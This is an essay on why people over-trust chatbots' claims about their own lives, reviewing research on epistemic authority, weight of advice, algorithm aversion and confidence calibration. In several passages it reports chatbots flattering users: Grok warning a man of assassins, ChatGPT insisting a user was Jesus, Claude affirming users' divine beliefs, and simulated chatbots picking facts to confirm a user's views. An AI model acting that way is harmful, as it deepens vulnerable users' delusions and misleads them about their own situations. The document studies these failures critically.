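# Why people believe what machines tell them about their own lives

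## What a machine would need in order to know about your life

Over-trust means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability on that question justifies. A driver who follows a satellite navigator down a closed road over-trusts it, and so does someone who gives up a career because an online quiz rated them unsuited to it. Statements about a person's own character, future or safety deserve separate treatment, because the person often cannot check them and the machine often had no way of finding them out. Chatbots have made such statements common. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It answers a question about the state of your marriage about as quickly and fluently as one about the boiling point of water. PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced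 someone it had become sentient*, which draws on a BBC investigation, reports that in August 2025 Adam Hourican, a retired civil servant in Northern Ireland, sat at his kitchen table at three in the morning with a knife and a hammer, waiting for assassins that the chatbot Grok had warned him about.

A warning like that is an unverifiable personal claim, meaning a statement about a user's private situation that the model cannot check. Philosophy and psychology have precise terms for what such a claim lacks.

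### Authority, weight and calibration

An epistemic authority is a person or thing in a better position than you to answer a given question correctly. A radiographer looking at an X-ray of your wrist has authority on whether you broke a bone, but not on whether your sister has forgiven you. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, favours accounts that base authority on a superior position and reliability, without requiring the authority to hold beliefs or intend to communicate. An AI system could qualify on such an account. Lange also describes the idea that a person facing an authority who reliably outperforms them should replace their own reasons entirely with the authority's. This advice depends on the authority being reliable, and a machine that is reliable on one subject may not be on another.

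Psychologists measure how far people actually move towards advice. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that two cities are 300 kilometres apart, is told 400 and settles on 330, they have moved 30 of the 100 kilometres towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it outright scores 1.

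Weight of advice alone does not show whether someone has trusted the advice too much. If two people are equally accurate and made their estimates independently, the right weight is 0.5, which means settling halfway between the two estimates. But suppose a woman puts the chance that her partner is hiding debts at 20%, a chatbot answers 80%, and she ends at 50%. Her weight of advice is also 0.5, but the chatbot had no information about the debts beyond what she had typed. Unless it reasoned better than she did about her own description, its answer deserved a weight close to zero.

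Calibration is how closely stated confidence (how sure an output sounds, in numbers or words) matches how often statements made with that confidence are true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them.

### What earns authority

A machine's statement about your life deserves belief only if the machine has access to the fact, through a route such as a sensor, a search or your own report by which the fact could have influenced the output. One test for access is to imagine the fact reversed and ask whether anything that reaches the machine would change. A thermometer passes because a colder room changes its reading. A chatbot asked whether a neighbour opens your post fails, except to the extent that you have noticed something and typed it in.

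Even with access to the right inputs, a machine can produce wrong conclusions. Someone must also have checked its past answers against the truth, on the same kind of question and in cases that were not used to build it. A model's high scores on medical examinations are little evidence that it will be right about whether a rash it has never seen is dangerous, and no evidence that it will be right about whether the user's doctor is lying.

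Finally, the machine's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. But this calibration is of little use if the machine has no access to facts about the user's life. If one user in a thousand were under surveillance, a program that gave every user a "1 in 1,000 chance" would be perfectly calibrated, but no user would learn anything about their own case.

A layperson can seldom inspect any of this directly. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. Most of these are little help in judging a chatbot's verdict on someone's private life. A chatbot can produce many fluent arguments, but Goldman treats quickness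 and smoothness as doubtful signs of mastery, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. It is easy to get a second chatbot to agree, but it will be working from the same typed account. High benchmark scores measure performance on other subjects. Bias is also a concern, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A track record helps only if a layperson can eventually check the outcomes, which is impossible for a claim about a hidden watcher who leaves no trace.

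People grant authority without working through such a list. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says that patients defer to clinicians because of their training, experience and knowledge, whereas trust in a calculator or a clock depends on its design, its calibration and the user's confidence that it works. Chatbots are instruments too, but they explain themselves in sentences, and many users treat them more like clinicians. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by the philosopher Hauswald that AI can count as an authority in a functional sense, because the asymmetry of knowledge, the opacity and the deference all resemble those found with human authorities. Of these, only the asymmetry of knowledge gives anyone a reason to believe the output, since opacity and deference are present whether or not it is right. But on private matters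 the user usually knows more than the model, which has only a few paragraphs about the user's life.

Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, use the term "authority projection" for users treating an AI as an authority. Their scale runs from occasionally saying "you're the expert on this", through regularly placing the AI's judgment above one's own, to treating it as a sovereign or divine authority. They add that deference is often appropriate, as with doctors. The scale measures how users regard the machine, so a user can score at the top even when the machine has no access to anything they are asking about.

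### What a chatbot can draw on

Everything a model learned before the conversation began comes from its training data, which cover general matters such as how tracking devices work or what usually locks people out of their phones. The data contain little or nothing about the user unless the user is a public figure or has published a lot under their own name. Even then, the data cannot include what happened last night.

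A chatbot learns private facts about a user mainly from the conversation, which is often its only source. Users mention only what they noticed and chose to share, in their own words, and the chatbot can't see what they left out. They may also reveal more than they meant to, such as their mood, their first language, or a contradiction between what they said on Monday and what they said on Tuesday. When the chatbot describes someone else, for example by saying that a colleague is jealous, it has only the user's account to go on.

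Stored memory lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT does not search the whole history for every response, and the sources shown beneath an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Factual recall was 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to OpenAI's own figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, so about one test in six still fails. Even accurate memory can mislead. If a user types a suspicion in March and it turns up in an answer in June, the user may think the machine found it out for itself.

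Search tools and connected apps can give a model access to information it otherwise lacks. According to PPC Land's *Google's AI assistant learned to read your Gmail inbox*, Google's Gemini formerly worked only from the current conversation and public data. In January 2026 Google began letting some subscribers in the United States connect it to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and their search history. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing his licence plate number and getting it from Gemini, which found it in one of his photographs. This is access in the full sense, because a different plate would have meant a different photograph and a different answer. Woodward also gives an example of access that leads to a wrong conclusion. Hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course, which show where a man was but not why, may lead to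 the inference that he loves golf, when in fact he goes because he loves his son.

Most tool results provide little evidence for the private claims that people base on them. A web search can confirm that a security company has an office in the user's town, but this has almost no bearing on whether the company is following the user. A scan might find tracking software on a phone, but a model in an ordinary chat window cannot see who is sitting in the car across the road.

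### Why a "yes" adds nothing to what the user typed

Suppose no such tool is in play. Let S be the private fact (someone has the user under surveillance), E the account that the user types, and O the chatbot's output. S may well influence E, because real surveillance makes odd events more likely and the user reports odd events. But S can reach O only by way of E. Once the account is fixed, the output depends on the model's training and on chance in its choice of words, and neither varies with whether anybody is watching this particular user. In symbols:

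P(O | E, S) = P(O | E, not S)

Bayes' rule updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the new evidence is the machine's output. Once a user has taken the typed evidence into account, the output is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and reading the output should not change the probability of the claim.

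The words "already counted" matter because a stranger who saw only the chatbot's reply could infer some of what the user had reported, while the user already has that information.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a user misses this and that the probability they are under surveillance starts at 1 in 1,000. Then something odd happens that is three times as likely if they are under surveillance as if they are not. The user describes it to the chatbot and asks whether someone is watching, and the chatbot says "yes". The user treats this answer as coming from an independent witness who says "yes" in 95% of real cases and 5% of false ones, which would give it a likelihood ratio of 19. The user then asks the chatbot again.

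| What the user has counted | Odds on surveillance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| The odd event | 3 : 999 | 0.3% |
| The event and one "yes" as a witness | 57 : 999 | 5.4% |
| The event and two | 1,083 : 999 | 52% |
| The event and three | 20,577 : 999 | 95% |
| The event and any number of answers, correctly counted | 3 : 999 | 0.3% |

The multiplications in the table are all correct. The only error is the 19, which would be appropriate for a witness who had gone outside and looked.

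Giving the same account to a different chatbot does not help either. Goldman argues that a thousand followers who take all their opinions from a guru count for no more than the guru alone, and that a rumour gains no support when a fourth person repeats it if all four accepted the same story uncritically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind these examples is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some force when the person repeating a claim exercises some judgment. An editor who hears ten rumours, looks into them and prints one gives readers some evidence by choosing it. A chatbot's agreement could similarly be evidence about whether the user's story is coherent, but not about who is outside, because the chatbot has no information about that except the story.

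Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens to people who do treat such replies as fresh data. Their imaginary user sees some initial data d₀, settles on a hypothesis and types it in. A sycophantic chatbot then returns a new example d₁, drawn from what that hypothesis predicts and not from the world. Averaged over all the hypotheses such users might have picked and all the examples they might receive, the probability of any hypothesis h after the exchange equals its probability before:

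E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Each of these users receives a sample of their own expectations, so they get no closer to the truth as a group, even though each grows steadily surer of the hypothesis they happened to type. Batista and Griffiths stress that this requires no wishful thinking, because the user reasons correctly from one false premise, that the examples come from the world. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) builds the same mistake into a simulated user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial.

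### When the output does add something

The argument depends on the person having already drawn every conclusion that the evidence they typed supports. Few people do, so a chatbot can help by pointing out conclusions they missed.

A chatbot may supply general knowledge that the user lacks. Suppose the user sees a drone over the garden and thinks this is three times as likely if they are under surveillance, which raises their estimated probability of surveillance from 0.1% to 0.3%. They then learn from the chatbot that estate agents and hobbyists often fly drones. If a drone is in fact about as likely without surveillance as with it, the probability falls back towards 0.1%. General knowledge can also raise the probability, since a phone alert about an unknown tracking tag may be much stronger evidence of surveillance than the user supposed. In both cases the user learns something about drones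 or tags that they could look up elsewhere, and applies it to their own case.

The output may instead contain better reasoning from the same facts. A user who hears "three times likelier" may easily conclude that the chance of surveillance is three in four. A chatbot that starts from the 1 in 1,000 and works through the calculation gets 0.3%. The user can then gain what Goldman calls direct justification, which means that they accept the premises and the step to the conclusion, and no longer need to rely on the speaker's authority. A bare "yes" doesn't give them this. Even with better knowledge and reasoning, the chatbot can only bring the user to the figure that the typed evidence supports.

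Tools with real access remove the ceiling, because they open a route from S to O that doesn't depend on the user's account. If a chatbot runs a scan and the scan finds spyware, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Its size depends on how often such scans find real spyware and how often they raise false alarms, so a tested record matters here too. It also matters which facts the chatbot chooses to report. In one of the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot could report only true facts, but it chose those that best supported the opinion the user had just expressed. Simulated users still reached 99% confidence in a falsehood more often than they did with an impartial chatbot.

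### A machine that earned some authority

Machines can learn about people's personalities from their digital traces. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes, the clicks by which users endorse pages and posts. Facebook friends also judged them with a questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56 and the friends' judgments at 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Stanford News (2015) reported that only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy.

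This model had access to relevant information, since it received people's Likes directly and people with different personalities tend to like different things. It also had a record of predictions checked against people's answers. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a later study that reused the predictions for 9,327 people, describes the method as ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers split the sample into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and rotate, so that each prediction is for someone whose answers the model has not seen. Reusing the predictions did not test their accuracy again. The original study provides a better check because it compared the computer's judgments with outcomes outside the questionnaire, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments did better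 than friends' judgments, and for some outcomes better than people's ratings of themselves.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means the computer correctly places a person above or below average on a trait about 69 times in 100, compared with about 66 for the friends and 50 for a coin toss. The advantage is real but modest, and a program that presented such verdicts as certain would be badly calibrated. The result also comes from one model, one kind of data and one kind of answer, so it doesn't support a chatbot's claim, based on three messages, that their author is "someone who gives too much".

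### Reassurance needs the same grounds

The same argument applies when the answer is "no". If a chatbot with no access says "no, nobody is watching you", that answer also has a likelihood ratio of 1. A woman whose former partner once hid a tracker in her car might reasonably put the chance that he has done it again at 30%. If she treats one soothing "no" as if it came from an independent witness of the same quality as before, her estimate drops to about 2%, and she may stop looking.

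A machine's reassurance about a user's state of mind is no better founded. Sharma and colleagues found "you're not crazy" among the phrases Claude used when it affirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or divine beings. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him to believe that he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after he told it he was worried about being delusional. A clinician who examined him could have had grounds to calm that worry or act on it. Similarly, a mechanic's look underneath the car is the evidence that ought to move the woman from 30%, in either direction.

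## How much weight people give machine advice, by subject

Psychologists were measuring how far people follow machine advice long before people could ask a chatbot about their marriage. Their two best-known findings appear to contradict each other. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over machine advice of equal or better quality, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse preference.

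### Two findings that seem to conflict

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play a university admissions officer. Participants read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real former business students, and forecast how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

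The researchers varied what people saw before any money was at stake. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus on ten new students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

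In the first study, betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even those 610 tended to be less willing to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

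In the first study, people who had watched the model also had less confidence in it, averaging 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among people with no experience of it. People's confidence in themselves barely fell after they saw their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference, measured by weight of advice. The researchers showed 202 people a photograph of a man, asked them to guess how heavy he was, gave them the figure of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only took an average. The researchers repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' chart positions and with guesses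 about how much one person would like another on a date.

| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The result of the romance experiment surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice labeled as human, but participants gave it about 0.11 less.

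The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Nobody in the experiments in the table saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't seen one either, chose the model more often than the human. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. Several of Dietvorst's studies compared it with the participant's own judgment, which people tend to overrate. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without feedback, people's preference for the algorithm was weaker over their own estimate than over a stranger's.

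For claims about someone's private life, the lack of feedback probably matters most. Dietvorst's participants grew wary after seeing a forecast next to the true result. If a chatbot tells a man that his colleagues secretly despise him, he will seldom find out whether the claim is true, so he may never have the experience that made those participants cautious. Neither team tested claims of this kind, so this is an inference from their results.

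### Which subjects people will hand to a machine

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) statistically combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. Nothing else that Bailey and colleagues examined, including participants' age and gender, independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice.

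An adviser's description can be wrong, and Bailey and colleagues warn that people may give inaccurate advice too much weight when it seems to come from a good source. Even when an adviser sounds poor, people move 32% of the way towards the advice. If a man thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour opens his post, and an adviser with no access to the facts puts it at 90%, moving that far would take him to about 36%. Most of these experiments concerned quantities such as distances or prices, so this example is not a prediction about suspicions. But when the adviser had a neutral description, people took more advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, which gives no reason to expect them to be more cautious about private matters.

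The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. If ten people average 0.4, all of them may have moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or four may have adopted it fully while six ignored it. People in such experiments often either adopt advice fully or ignore it. The few who fully adopt a false claim are the ones in danger, and the average gives little information about them.

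A second meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), combined 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. The studies covered more than 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated whether people would think AI more capable than humans at each kind of decision, and whether the decision called for attention to the individual. Qin and colleagues predicted that people would prefer AI only where it seemed more capable and the task was impersonal.

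The figures below express preferences as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Zero means no preference, and a positive number means people preferred AI. If scores follow bell curves, a d of −0.43 means that a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 38 times in 100. The figures leave out eight outliers.

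| Coders' view of the task | Preference for AI (d) | Samples | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, impersonal | 0.27 | 46 | 8,784 |
| AI more capable, personal | −0.43 | 14 | 3,400 |
| AI less capable, personal | −0.36 | 53 | 15,853 |
| AI less capable, impersonal | −0.47 | 35 | 9,615 |

People favour AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does both at least as well as people do. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, attributes this reluctance to a wish to be unique. He told MIT that people see AI as working by rote and feel that it cannot grasp their personal situations. Emotion does not seem to be the reason, because the pattern disappeared when Qin and colleagues sorted the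 same tasks by how emotional they were instead of by how much they called for personal attention.

The row for personal tasks at which AI seems more capable is closest to a chatbot's verdict on someone's life, but it rests on the fewest samples. Its results agree fairly well, and Qin and colleagues would expect most new studies of such tasks to find aversion too. The age of the studies is a bigger limitation, since the newest articles on their list date from 2022 and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The participants were judging hiring software, robot waiters, diagnostic programs and imaginary machines, and almost none had held a long conversation with any of them.

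*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covers two decades of research on consumers' reactions to AI, with 440 results from 76,142 people. The average d is −0.21, a mild aversion, but results vary so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from about −1.2 to 0.8. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. They have become less negative over time, especially when people judge how competent or effective the AI is, and the average is close to zero in the most recent years. Effects are also smaller in more realistic experiments, so some of the older aversion may reflect how people answer questionnaires about hypothetical machines.

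The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worst to AI with a body, whereas Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than algorithms. The meta-analyses sampled different studies and used different categories, and the contradiction is a reason to treat the finer patterns in either with some caution. Both support the broader point that people have no general attitude to "AI advice" that would help or hinder a chatbot.

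### Preferring a source and over-trusting it

Comparing how much weight people give two sources shows which one they prefer, but not whether they give either the right amount. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm, but they gave its advice a weight of only 0.45, even though that advice, an average of 415 people's guesses, was just one pound off. They would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

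People can also prefer human advice and still over-trust a machine. A woman might give her sister's opinion about whether her husband is lying a weight of 0.6 and a chatbot's opinion 0.3. If the chatbot knows only what she typed and has pointed out nothing she had missed, 0.3 is still too high. The aversion in the meta-analyses therefore doesn't show that people are safe from bad machine advice on personal matters.

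Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, tested over-trust directly by making the machine's advice bad. In their first experiment, 157 people chose a portable phone charger from a set of six. Two were identical to two others except that they cost more or held less charge. Participants answered questions about their phone use and travel habits, supposedly to train a recommendation system, and then watched a waiting screen. The system actually recommended either the better pair or the worse pair at random.

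With no recommendation, 9.1% of people picked an inferior charger. When the system recommended inferior chargers, 49% picked one. The screen showed all the prices and capacities, so nobody needed expert knowledge to see which chargers were inferior.

To check whether people simply weren't paying attention, Banker and Khetani had some participants in a second experiment choose a pair of headphones before the system made its recommendation. Among those later shown an inferior recommendation, 77% picked the better pair at first, and 60% did after seeing the recommendation. This comparison involved few people, but a larger experiment with 533 participants supports the main result. There, 45% chose inferior chargers when the system recommended them, compared with 6.3% when it made no recommendation. The effect appeared whether the chargers differed on two features or nine.

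Banker and Khetani think people followed the bad recommendations because they believed the algorithm knew more about the product. The experiments did not include a human recommender, so they cannot show whether a shop assistant giving the same bad advice would have done less damage. They do show over-trust in the strict sense, because the recommendation was picked at random and deserved no weight. The questionnaire and the waiting screen made the system look as if it knew its customers, but Banker and Khetani did not test a version without them, so we can't tell how much that appearance contributed.

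People can also admire an adviser without changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered participants a chance to win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

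Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). But average planned donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot and the humans may have had similar effects partly because they gave almost the same advice. When they named a sum, the chatbot's averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. The experiment therefore gives little idea of what people would do if a chatbot they trusted pressed them to do something they did not want to do.

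### Why people take personal matters to chatbots

People's use of language models gives some reason to doubt that they dislike machine advice on personal matters. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice.

Some of this is probably due to timing, since most of the evidence for aversion predates modern chatbots and the aversion was already fading. Experiments also often compare a machine with a doctor or a recruiter who is ready to help, while someone awake at two in the morning may be choosing between a chatbot and an internet forum. The chatbot may be the better choice in that case. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' answers with the most popular replies on Reddit and ranked the models' answers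 higher overall, including on effectiveness and warmth.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* describes an earlier study in which 404 people read answers to dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. They found ChatGPT's answers more helpful and empathetic than the columnists', but would still have preferred to hear from a human.

Another explanation concerns Lu's central claim, that people resist AI because they think it cannot grasp their situation. If that is right, a chatbot that responds to the details of their situation removes the objection. When someone types that her manager left her out of a meeting, a reply about her manager and the meeting feels like individual attention.

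Some evidence suggests that conversation shapes advice in this way. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the chatbot outside any conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live chats, it suggested giving little more than a third of that on average. The researchers conclude that the chatbot came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating the user's point of view. Participants also saw advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or a chatbot. These results make it plausible that advice can seem to fit a person well because that person's own words shaped it, but they do not show that this apparent fit makes people follow it.

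Luettgau and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of AI), come closer to testing that. They had a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. In half of the advice groups, the researchers also gave the model each participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

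Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups and 59.5% of those in the hobby group said they had followed the advice. Having the personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

That is a small gain given how much more the model knew. If people mainly wanted an adviser that had information about them, the added information should have made more difference. Conversation alone may already have made the advice feel personal enough, which would fit the explanation being tested. Equally, the suggestions may have been sensible and easy to carry out. Even the four-point gain need not reflect an illusion, because the questionnaire gave the model relevant facts. Luettgau and colleagues think the gain most likely came from the advice becoming more useful and feasible.

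More worryingly, people adjusted little to the stakes. More than 60% said they had followed advice even when a grading program rated it as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. The figure was still 62% among people with the most severe problems, though this was lower than for moderate problems. Sensible people might demand more evidence before leaving a job than before trying a new bedtime, but there is little sign that these people did.

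The headline figure should be discounted somewhat because it comes from people's own reports, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. The 59.5% in the hobby group suggests that it took little to count as "following advice". The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend. The researchers also measured whether people acted on suggestions, not whether they believed statements about themselves. Someone can follow the suggestion to call his brother without accepting the chatbot's explanation of why the brother stopped calling.

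*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, varied personalisation more thoroughly. It analysed data from 992 people who talked to a language model about their relationships once a day for five days. One version of the model started afresh each day, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile built from a long questionnaire.

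Participants rated the two personalised versions as much more tailored to them, but did not consistently trust them more. After the first session, they were less inclined to take advice from them than from the plain version (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model can seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone too soon. However, the memory version had no stored memories on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may alone have put people off.

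After the last session, the researchers tested over-reliance with a separate task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Those who had used the memory version accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

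Repetition had a more consistent effect than personalisation. Over the five days, people in all three groups increasingly saw the model as close to them, competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert on the subject. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people's preferences about whom to turn to also shifted during a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, even when they had not chosen AI support.

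The evidence gives little support to the idea that people trust a chatbot because it remembers them. They may still trust it because it seems to know their circumstances. Neither large trial could test this, because even the plain models could respond to whatever the user had typed in that session, and that may be enough to give this impression. A proper test would compare the same advice given in a conversation that repeats people's details back to them and as a fixed text, and would include some wrong advice. The DeepMind trial also had no group that did not use chatbots, so it is hard to separate the effect of talking to one every day from the effect of answering the same survey five times.

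Whether people follow medical advice from a machine can depend heavily on the setting. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined themselves as patients and followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Lu also uses medical diagnosis as a standard example of a task people want humans to do. Yet in the UK trial, people followed the chatbot most on health, at 73.0%, compared with 70.5% on relationships and 64.8% on careers. Only the gap between health and careers was larger than chance would readily explain.

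Banker and Khetani's one medical experiment suggests that people who have not thought through their options might be more at risk of following poor advice. The researchers asked 120 people to imagine a muscle injury that kept hurting and to choose among five treatments, two of which a recommendation system endorsed. One of the two was an expensive physiotherapist, which the researchers counted as the inferior choice because medical guidance was to see a physician. Among people who had not already thought the options through, 21% chose the physiotherapist when the system was described as highly developed, and 4% when it was described as new and barely tested. There was no such difference among people who had first compared all the treatments in pairs. The groups were small, and the overall pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

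These findings do not show how people treat a wrong medical answer from a chatbot. The participants in the UK trial were not patients, most of their questions were not technical, and the researchers screened out the few replies that looked harmful. Following mostly sound suggestions about sleep or exercise is reasonable. Over-trust would show up only if some answers were false and people followed those just as readily, as half of the shoppers in Banker and Khetani's study did when the worse chargers were recommended.

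## How stated confidence changes what people believe

People who cannot check an answer can still judge it by how sure it sounds. This is sensible with other people, who tend to speak more firmly about what they saw than about what they are guessing. It works with a chatbot only if the chatbot expresses more confidence when its answers are right and readers adjust their beliefs by a suitable amount. Either condition can hold without the other, since readers may ignore well-placed hedges or respond carefully to wording that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

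### How a model produces a confidence figure

A language model has an internal measure of confidence that users rarely see. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. When the model writes a short answer instead, they can show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

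Users see the model's verbal confidence, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "85%", rather than its internal probability. The model produces these words by predicting likely text, as it does with everything it writes, and they may not match that probability. Researchers test verbal confidence by asking the model for a number with each answer, or in a follow-up message, and comparing the numbers with how often the answers match an answer key.

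Suppose three programs answer the same 20 questions and each gets 12 right, which is 60%.

| Program | Stated confidence and results | Average confidence minus accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on ten answers (7 right), 60% on ten (5 right) | +15 points | 0.60 | 0.255 |
| B | 60% on all twenty (12 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| C | 90% on ten (9 right), 30% on ten (3 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.150 |

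The third column shows overconfidence. Program A's average confidence is 75%, which is 15 points above its 60% accuracy. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Program A's 12 right and 8 wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 pairs and ties in 46, so the AUC is (35 + 23) / 96, or 0.60.

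Program B is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help people decide which answers to doubt. Program C is just as well calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

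### What audits of recent models found

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B) on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, and found them very overconfident. The models got between 16% and 29% of answers right, but their stated confidence averaged roughly 85% to 98%, which was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they computed internally for the same questions. On four easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the internal probabilities.

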